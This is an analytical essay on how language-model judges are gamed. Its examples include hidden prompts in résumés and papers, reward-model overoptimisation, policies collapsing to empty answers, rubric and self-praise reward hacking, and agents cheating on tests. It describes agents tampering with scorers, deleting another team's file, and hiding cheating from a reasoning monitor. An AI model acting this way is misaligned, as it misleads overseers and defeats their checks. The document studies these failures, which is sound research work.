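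Part of the decline is simple arithmetic. Ten places always add up to 55, so one person's gain is somebody else's loss, and when all ten manipulate the average gain must be zero however gullible the judge is. Suppose a text always lifts a résumé above every résumé without it. If k people use it, they share the top k places, and their average place is (k + 1)/2 instead of 5.5. Each therefore gains (10 − k)/2 places on average, and each of the others loses k/2. If the employer interviews the top three and the candidates are otherwise equal, the results are:

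| People manipulating | Places each gains | Places each of the others loses | Manipulator's chance of an interview | Chance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 38% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | – | 30% | – |

In the last row, everyone is where they would have been without manipulation, but they have also spent effort and risked being caught. Still, no applicant has a reason to stop. If m of Dana's nine rivals use the text, her average place is (m + 2)/2 if she joins them and (m + 11)/2 if she abstains. Joining improves her average place by 4.5, whatever m is. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by manipulating but all would be better off if nobody did.

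The real texts probably had less effect when many applicants used them. If eight manipulators had all moved above the other two while keeping their own order, at least half of the eight would have risen. With DeepSeek, almost none did, so the model seems to have largely stopped responding to the text. Ten commands to rank ten different people first also contradict one another.

It is therefore unclear how much an applicant would lose by abstaining. Baxi and colleagues did not study the effects on candidates who left their résumés alone, but those candidates' average losses can be calculated from the manipulators' gains. DeepSeek's lone manipulator gained 4.158 places with praise, so the nine rivals fell an average of 0.46 places. If eight of the ten manipulate and gain an average of only 0.1 places, the other two fall an average of 0.4. Baxi and colleagues also never had strong and weak candidates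 manipulate together in a mixed pool, so their results don't show whether the stronger ones would recover their lead if everyone did it.

Hidden text is still rare enough that most applicants who use it don't compete with anyone else who does. If 1% of résumés contain it, as in the hireEZ data, and users are spread evenly, someone who hides text in a pool of ten applicants has a 91% chance of being the only one. Polishing a résumé with a chatbot is much more common, so applicants who do it are more likely to compete with one another.

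A fixed pass mark doesn't limit how many applicants can pass. If the pass mark is 70 and ten applicants would each score 65, all ten can pass by adding a hidden sentence that raises their scores by ten points. No applicant loses a place, but the hospital has to interview people it meant to reject. If it has time for only three interviews, though, it must choose among those who passed, so the applicants are competing again.

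### When good writing stops being evidence

If a trick raised every applicant's score by the same amount, the ranking would be the same as if nobody had used it, and only the effort would be wasted. Employers lose information when the trick helps some applicants more than others, or when the writing itself was part of the evidence.

Spence's signalling theory explains when writing can be evidence of ability. Suppose being recognised as able is worth $100 to an applicant, and each unit of polish in a letter takes effort worth $2 for able applicants and $5 for less able ones. A letter with slightly more than 20 units identifies an able applicant, because a less able one would need more than $100 of effort to match it. The able applicant needs about $40.

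Now suppose a chatbot reduces these costs to $1 and $1.25. A less able applicant can produce 20 units for $25, and 80 units for $100, the full value of the prize. Able applicants therefore need more than 80 units to stand out, and they spend about $80. Proving ability has become twice as expensive even though each unit of writing is cheaper. In general, an able applicant spends the value of the prize multiplied by the ratio of the able applicant's unit cost to the less able applicant's. As the two costs get closer, that spending approaches the whole prize, and when they are equal, letters can no longer distinguish able applicants from less able ones.

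*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) develops this argument in a model that includes the companies selling the assistance. Easier imitation can leave society worse off even when employers still identify every able applicant, because the extra signalling can outweigh the savings in effort. A provider can profit by improving its tool for less able users, since able users then have to buy more help to stay ahead. In other cases, able applicants stop trying to stand out, and all applicants send similar letters.

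*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) adds a second difference between people. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more. An observer sees only the final action. As the stakes rise or manipulation becomes easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. The hospital might then learn from a strong cover letter mainly that Dana is good at writing them. Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more observers see an action can make it less informative to the existing ones. If fifty employers screened the same online profile, Dana would have more reason to game it, and the hospital could learn less from it than if the hospital were the only reader.

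### What ChatGPT did to pitches

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, measured the loss of information directly. In 2023 they recruited 343 people through the research recruitment site Prolific to write job applications or pitches for a new business. Each person wrote for one field in which they had experience and one in which they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with the option to revise using it. Another 801 people with relevant hiring or investing experience each read eight pitches, knowing which writers had been allowed ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer had real experience.

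Access to ChatGPT raised the average quality rating slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and made the ratings more alike. The versions with ChatGPT were always second drafts, so some of the improvement may have come from revising. With or without ChatGPT, readers gave writers an average 45% chance of being experienced, when about half were. But with ChatGPT, readers were less certain which writers were experienced, and were willing to pay about $39 for a background check or market research, up from $37.

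Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%. The 4% is an increase in the readers' uncertainty. The 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error, while the squared error itself rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Even without ChatGPT, the readers' squared error was higher than the 0.25 they would have had by answering "50%" every time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT made experience harder to recognise, but the pitches gave readers little usable information even without it.

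The effect could also go the other way. In the researchers' model, the direction depends on whether AI improves experts' pitches more than non-experts'. Overall, it helped non-experts slightly more, though the evidence for that difference was weak. Among writers from countries where English is not a main language, it helped experts more, and readers became better at identifying them. This may be because experts can direct and correct ChatGPT even in imperfect English, while non-experts lack both the knowledge and the language to do so.

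### What happened on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert studied a real market in which workers could choose whether to use AI. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it was tailored to the job, and used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

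Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were more likely to complete the job successfully. By spring 2024, the average time had fallen from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, while the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

After ChatGPT, the value employers placed on a proposal one standard deviation better tailored fell from about $26 to $15. This understates the decline, because tailoring had also become more varied and a standard deviation covered more points on the scale. The value of one extra point fell from about $9 to $3. Cowgill and colleagues found that pitches became more alike, and the results may differ because only some workers on Freelancer.com used AI. So writing can lose its value as evidence without everyone's writing becoming the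 same.

Cui, Dias and Ye found that employers on the site began to rely more on workers' reputations. Reputation was a poor substitute for tailoring as a signal of ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker other than tailoring, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The correlation between tailoring and ability had been 0.55.

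In their simulation without any written signal, average wages fell by 5% and workers' total benefit fell by 4%. Employers hired the most able workers less often, because those workers tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price. Employers still gained slightly, by less than 1%, because lower wages outweighed the loss of ability. This is an extreme case, since employers still placed some value on tailoring in 2024, but it suggests that employers may have little financial reason to repair the signal.

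### Who pays for a stricter rule?

An employer that does want to respond can raise its cutoff to allow for gaming. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, examine what this does to the people who deserved to pass. They define the social burden of a rule f as

B(f) = E[lowest cost of being accepted under f | qualified]

Social burden is the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they choose to bear it. Milli and colleagues prove that, when costs rise as a person tries to look more qualified, an institution cannot improve on the accuracy of its original cutoff without increasing this burden. The most accurate cutoff is also the most burdensome of the sensible choices. They suggest that an institution should often choose a cutoff between the original and the most accurate one, accepting some gaming to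 reduce the burden on qualified people.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If gaming takes one group κ times as much effort or money as another, and their qualified members are otherwise alike, the gap in burden is κ − 1 times the second group's burden. Raising the cutoff therefore widens the gap whenever it raises the burden. The same can happen when gaming is equally hard for everyone but the features understate one group's quality. Milli and colleagues give the example of a screener that counts grammatical errors, which may indicate carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language.

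Researchers used 301,536 American credit scores to study the effect of raising a lender's cutoff. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cutoff increased the extra burden on creditworthy Black applicants at every level of difficulty the researchers tried for raising a score. The scores are real, but the difficulty of raising one is an assumption, and the data do not show how much anyone gamed them.

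In these models, the cost of gaming can include anything that makes a person reluctant to do it. An applicant who dislikes lying therefore faces a high cost, even though gaming a language model judge takes little effort.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that no single cutoff can be right for two groups when manipulation is harder for one than the other. Suppose everyone with a true score of 70 or more is qualified. Members of group A will inflate their scores by up to ten points, but those of group B will add only up to four because gaming is harder for them. The correct cutoff is 80 for A and 74 for B. At 77, the institution accepts unqualified people from A with true scores of 67 to 69 and rejects qualified people from B with true scores of 70 to 72.

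Within the range from 74 to 80, the institution wrongly accepts only members of A and wrongly rejects only members of B. Moving outside the range adds mistakes without preventing any, so even an institution that knows both groups' costs will favour A if it must use one rule for everyone.

Paying part of group B's costs sounds like an obvious solution, but it can backfire. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the institution pays 44% of the cost of gaming for group B and, now that the groups are more alike, raises its cutoff from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some qualified members of B who used to pass now fail, and those who still pass pay more despite the subsidy. Members of A lose too, and only the institution gains. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen, not that it usually does, and an institution could prevent it by promising to leave its decisions unchanged. (Other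 rules try to offset unequal access to writing tools directly.)

In these models, gaming by one applicant affects others only through the rule. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, let applicants affect one another directly. Each person's payoff is

benefit from the score − cost of own changes − harm from other people

and the last term can take different forms. In one version, it represents the risk of an audit. If one student falsely claims to be top of the class, a university may not notice, but if twenty do, it will probably investigate. The harm to each student depends on both their own exaggeration and other people's, so honest students lose nothing.

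In another version, people harm one another by making similar claims, whether or not the claims are true. Hossain and colleagues give the example of immigrants who try to gain admission by promising to settle in an underpopulated region. Those who don't intend to stay can still drive up rents for those who do.

Under certain assumptions about the costs and harms, each scoring rule leads to exactly one equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. An institution can calculate this equilibrium and train its rule to account for it. In nearly every setting tested on artificial data, rules trained this way made fewer errors than rules that ignored gaming. The advantage shrank as gaming became more costly and people stayed closer to the truth.

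The model doesn't cover competition for a limited number of places, because each person's score depends only on their own features. It therefore fits a pass mark better than a ranking. Still, it shows how manipulation could be limited if more manipulators make an audit more likely, because each new one then makes manipulating less attractive. In the ranking example, Dana's incentive to manipulate was the same however many rivals did.

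Auditing résumés for hidden text can harm honest applicants, because the software that looks for it raises false alarms. If many applicants hid text and the hospital responded by automatically rejecting every flagged file, it would also reject people who had hidden nothing.

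## What happens when a model is trained against the judge?

Unlike Dana, who has to decide whether to game the hospital's screener, a policy (the model in training) can end up gaming a judge without deciding to, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a medical question, and one ends with a remark about its own thoroughness. If the judge scores that answer half a point higher than it deserves, training makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever set the answer apart from the other seven, including the remark. More answers then contain the remark and get the extra half point, so training reinforces it further.

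Random errors in the judge's scores do less harm than bias, because they mostly cancel out over many answers, whereas bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

### The cost of leaving the starting model

Developers often restrain training by charging the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain this method in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The policy π is trained to maximise

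J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for an output x, and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log[π(x)/π₀(x)] over the outputs that π produces, so an output that is now 100 times as likely contributes log 100, or about 4.6. The number β sets how much reward is needed to justify moving away from π₀.

The best policy under this objective is

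π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take the net value of an output as its reward minus its share of the penalty, r(x) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)]. If one output had a higher net value than another, the policy could do better by producing it more often, which would also raise its penalty. At the optimum all outputs have the same net value, and solving for π(x) gives the formula.

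So β plays the part of the cost of gaming. Suppose the starting model uses a trick once in 10,000 answers, the judge gives answers with the trick 2 points too many, and all answers otherwise earn the same. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the trick by exp(2/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 23% |
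| 0.2 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 99.998% |

The trick goes from rare to dominant over a fairly narrow range of β. Its initial rarity gives little protection, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change. A trick that starts in one in 10,000 answers appears in more than half of them when β falls below about 0.22, and one that starts in one in a million does so below about 0.14.

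Unlike the risk of a ban, this penalty applies equally to gaming the judge and to real improvement. A brilliant answer that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and deserves 2 extra points gets the same boost as the trick, so a β high enough to suppress the trick also suppresses the answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β is zero, the objective does not depend on the starting model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then produces only the highest-scoring outputs, which would make a model repetitive even if the judge were perfect.

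The formula gives the end point of training, but developers may stop well before it. A policy also can't learn a trick it never produces during training.

### When the true score starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they treated a large reward model's judgments as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

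The small models' scores kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the true score R with two formulas:

Best of n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed while it generates n answers and the reward model picks one. The constants a and b describe the early gain and the later damage, and vary with the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to the penalty above.) With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

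Random error alone would not produce such a fall. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, then quality would still rise with the score, but by half as much. A likely explanation for the fall is that the policy reached answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, where the reward model's errors were larger and more consistent.

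Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data both helped. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but, surprisingly, did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from the starting model, but at any given distance the true score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warned that this last result might depend on their settings.

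The policies were versions of GPT-3, so these numbers are dated, but the general pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits there too. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

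Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

A developer should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M. If K grows more slowly, the policy misses real improvements, and if it grows faster, the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which treated a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The law also implies that a modest improvement requires far more data, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

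### Full marks for an empty answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much cruder failure. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge's task should have been easy, because it saw the question, the smaller model's response and the correct answer, and only had to say whether the response matched.

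During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, its entire response was the same short phrase introducing reasoning that never followed. Nearly all the rest were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

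The run used a KL penalty with a coefficient β of only 0.01. By the formula above, an advantage of a tenth of a point then multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. This estimate is rough because the software also rescaled the rewards, but it shows that the penalty could do little to restrain the policy once it had found the phrase.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on other judges and five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge wrongly marked these responses correct, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

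| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, also trained on empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges are all old now, and current ones may do much better. The reason the largest Qwen model did worse than the one a tenth of its size is probably the more lasting lesson. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the correct answer with its own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. On a set of more open-ended questions, it fell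 only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Having the judge reason first and take a majority vote of five did not reliably help. It cut the large Qwen model's errors from 51% to 5% on one set of general questions, but raised them from 88% to 96% on the arithmetic. Longer reasoning protected GPT-5 Mini against most résumé attacks, so the benefit seems to depend on the judge and the task.

The last row of the table shows the researchers' remedy, a judge retrained on 160,000 graded answers from earlier work plus 20,000 first sentences of solutions, all labelled as wrong answers. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human graders. But most of the improvement seems to come from the ordinary grading examples, since the judge trained on those alone was already down to 1.1%.

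None of the ten test phrases was in the training data, so the retrained judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the ten phrases were fixed, while a policy in training would keep producing different responses. Zhao and colleagues did not report training a new policy against the improved judge. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the failure that prompted the work appeared only in training.

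### Satisfying the rubric

Experiments from 2026 produced failures that are harder to spot than a policy that answers every question with the same phrase, because they look more like good work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a grader marked as met. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

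At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the policy's grader that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel rejected most of the criteria for which the policy was newly earning credit. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

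The two graders made similar kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, and when it was on the right topic but missed the specific point. A hospital's screener could make the same errors with Dana, such as ticking a criterion that requires "SQL and Python" after finding only one of them.

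The rubric itself was a second problem, which better grading didn't solve. When the panel used the rubric on the medical questions, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could go wrong.

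The panel consists of language models, which may have their own bias against long answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. But accuracy fell as well as concision, so I would not attribute the result to that bias.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* isolates one bias at a time. The researchers gave a small Qwen model its usual score from a judge, plus half a point whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could track the score with and without it. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the full score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

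The policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, they began exploiting the favoured words around training step 116, but self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely to be good, so ordinary improvement also made the words more common. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so ordinary improvement worked against it. If this holds generally, policies first exploit the biases that accompany good work, which are also the hardest to recognise as gaming.

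Self-praise did the most damage once a model learned it. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, and the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the same preferences. A developer relying on that benchmark could have picked the worse model.

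These planted biases show what a policy can learn from a known flaw, but not how often real judges have such flaws.

*Rubric Dropout* offers a simple partial remedy: removing a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so the policy never has a fixed list to satisfy. Removing 30% to 50% worked best and improved the answers according to a stronger judge. This should help most when the judge's weakness is limited to particular criteria. If self-praise raises the judge's scores on every criterion, it will earn extra credit whichever ones remain. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

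A system can also come to resemble a judge without being trained on its scores. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a 2026 article about search systems, describes how developers find that using a judge inside their systems, for example to re-rank results, improves quality, and human assessors confirm the improvement. But as more developers do this, a leaderboard scored by a similar judge increasingly rewards systems for resembling the judge. The article recommends checking the leaderboard against fresh human judgments in every cycle, on the grounds that human judgment is the one thing developers cannot build into a system. This is slightly overstated, since a reward model is an attempt to build it in, but developers still can't build in human verdicts on work that nobody has submitted yet.

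### Agents that cheat on tasks

Much of the recent news about reward hacking concerns agents, models that use software to carry out tasks. In most of these cases, the agent cheats on a task, which can happen without a language model judge.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing start-up Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to the Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

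Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer as cheating, but also crossing boundaries in other ways. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using, which is bad behaviour but doesn't deceive a judge. The rates are good evidence that developers can make cheating rare, and that some have not, but they don't measure how often these models would flatter or mislead a language model grader.

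*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how cheating spreads between agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a successful cheat.

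Nobody was training these models, so the cheating came from what the agents read rather than from a habit learned through rewards. It also faded quickly in some conditions. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, barely more than the 32% that cheated without any earlier example. The closest human parallel is probably the applicants who copied hidden prompts from TikTok.

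One of Vaid's 17 experiments used a judge, an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still went on to cheat. An accurate judge does not necessarily stop agents from trying to cheat.

Agents also cheated more when they knew the scoring rule. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke out of a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how it was scored.

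### How a policy differs from an applicant

| | Dana | A policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One per vacancy | Often more than 100,000 |
| Feedback | An interview, a rejection or silence | A score for every answer |
| Cost | Her time, and the risk of a ban | Whatever the developer builds into the reward |
| Intent | She knows that she is gaming | None needed |

The number of attempts may be the most important difference between the policy and Dana. In the run that collapsed, the policy wrote four answers to each of 30,000 questions, or 120,000 in all. A trick that initially had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in an answer would turn up about twelve times, even if training never made it more common. Dana would have to think of the trick herself or copy it from someone.

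She also learns very little from the result. If the hospital doesn't reply, she can't tell whether the screener ignored her hidden sentence, a recruiter found it, or another applicant was better. A policy's score doesn't show why an answer received it either, but with several answers to the same question, the training program can compare an answer that uses the trick with one that doesn't. Attackers who have already seen a judge's scores have some of this advantage, though usually with far fewer attempts.

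The differences in cost and intent affect which defences can work. The threat of a ban can deter Dana, but a penalty affects a policy only if it appears in the policy's rewards during training. Even then, only detected gaming is penalised, so training can favour gaming that escapes detection. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

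A developer has more control over a policy than the hospital has over Dana. It can read every answer the policy has written, replace the judge halfway through training, and go back to a version saved before the gaming began. But it has to notice the gaming first, and it can't detect the gaming from the judge's scores, because they are highest when the gaming works.

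## Does the same gaming appear in peer review, exams and web search?

Researchers send papers to reviewers who may paste them into a chatbot, students hand in work that software may grade, and companies publish web pages that AI search tools read before recommending anything. Comparing these settings with hiring helps separate behavior specific to job applicants from what people do whenever a model might judge them.

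### Hidden requests for praise

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before formal review, contained hidden text asking AI tools for a good review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reported 18 such papers after another search. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the journal Nature also found 18, all related to computer science, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature's count of institutions is probably higher because it included every author, not just lead authors.

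Ten of the 18 papers Lin examined contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three outlined the review the model should write, with impressive strengths and trivial weaknesses. Seven papers used identical wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied it from one another, much as applicants copied prompts from TikTok and Reddit.

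Lin searched public preprints for known phrases, so the 18 preprints found are a minimum. An author could also hide text in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and a public search would miss it.

One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the rules forbid it. Lin doesn't accept this defence, because a trap only has to expose the reviewer, but a request for praise also benefits the author. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found one preprint with a fairer trap, which asked the model to include a particular phrase in the review and change nothing else.

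The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the same distinction that month in its *Publication Ethics*, which states that hiding text to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, while hiding text to detect AI use is acceptable. It compares the misconduct to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The organisers had found "a handful" of cases among papers already accepted. They reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reject the papers, because the event was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

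Murray later ran detection software on all 3,257 accepted papers still listed for that conference. It flagged three, all false alarms. Either the authors had removed the hidden text from their final versions, as Lin expected some would, or the software missed it.

If "a handful" means five, about one accepted paper in 650 contained a hidden request. In the hireEZ data, about one résumé in 1,400 contained hidden instructions. The numbers are too small and vague to show that researchers cheat more than applicants, but they are no evidence that researchers cheat less. Hidden text overall is more common in résumés only because applicants also hide keywords, which would be of little use in a paper.

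### Would the requests have worked?

In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues tested five of the prompts found in preprints. They inserted the prompts into two papers that another machine learning conference, ICLR, had rejected, and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The prompts had no measurable effect on the scores.

The short hidden prompts had little room to raise the scores, since GPT-4o had given the same two papers averages of 8.3 and 8.0 out of 10 in a preliminary trial with no hidden text. But the high starting point can't be the whole explanation, because a much longer prompt from earlier research did raise the scores, and so did prompts that the team wrote for the purpose. Collu and colleagues suspect that the short prompts failed partly because they contradicted the reviewer's explicit request for weaknesses as well as strengths.

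Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same leniency. Very simple hidden instructions brought acceptance rates as high as 100%, but many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without them, so an author would gain little by using them on those models.

In a larger test, the effect of a hidden instruction depended heavily on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from three past conferences, with and without one short hidden instruction much like those in the preprints. They looked at the papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. The ranges below cover the three conferences.

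| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers that reached 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |

The Gemini results look worse than they are, because those models had already given most papers at least 8. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 14% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so the hidden text lifted only about 9% of all the papers to 8. Three-quarters of that sample had actually been accepted, which explains some of the high scores. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of the same papers below 8, and the hidden text lifted almost none of them.

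GPT-4o-mini's range of success rates is harder to explain. The same instruction raised 92% of its low scores for ICLR 2023 and 26% for ICLR 2025, although both conferences used the same rating scale. A success rate measured on one year's papers may therefore poorly predict the next year's, even for the same model.

These experiments suggest that the requests found in 2025 would have worked on some models and failed on others, and an author could not know which model, if any, a reviewer would use. The reviewer also had to be willing to pass on the model's opinion. There is better evidence about that willingness, because conferences began to hide text themselves.

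### Conferences that set traps

For its 2026 conference, ICML let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited help from them. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper for any model that read it to include two phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of choosing any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

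The phrases revealed model use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use one. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. Of the 506, 398 were in an exchange in which authors review one another's work. ICML rejected the 497 papers these reviewers had submitted, about 2% of all submissions.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews. The share among people who had promised not to use a model must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some help. The trap also caught only reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and copied out its answer without removing the phrases. So models do read some submissions, as authors who hide requests for praise assume, but these figures don't show how often such a request would change a model's verdict.

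In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the organisers' instruction more than 80% of the time. That is far above GPT-5.4's rate in the experiment on reviews, but a model could reasonably agree to add a harmless phrase and still refuse to praise a weak paper, because only the praise conflicts with what the reviewer asked for.

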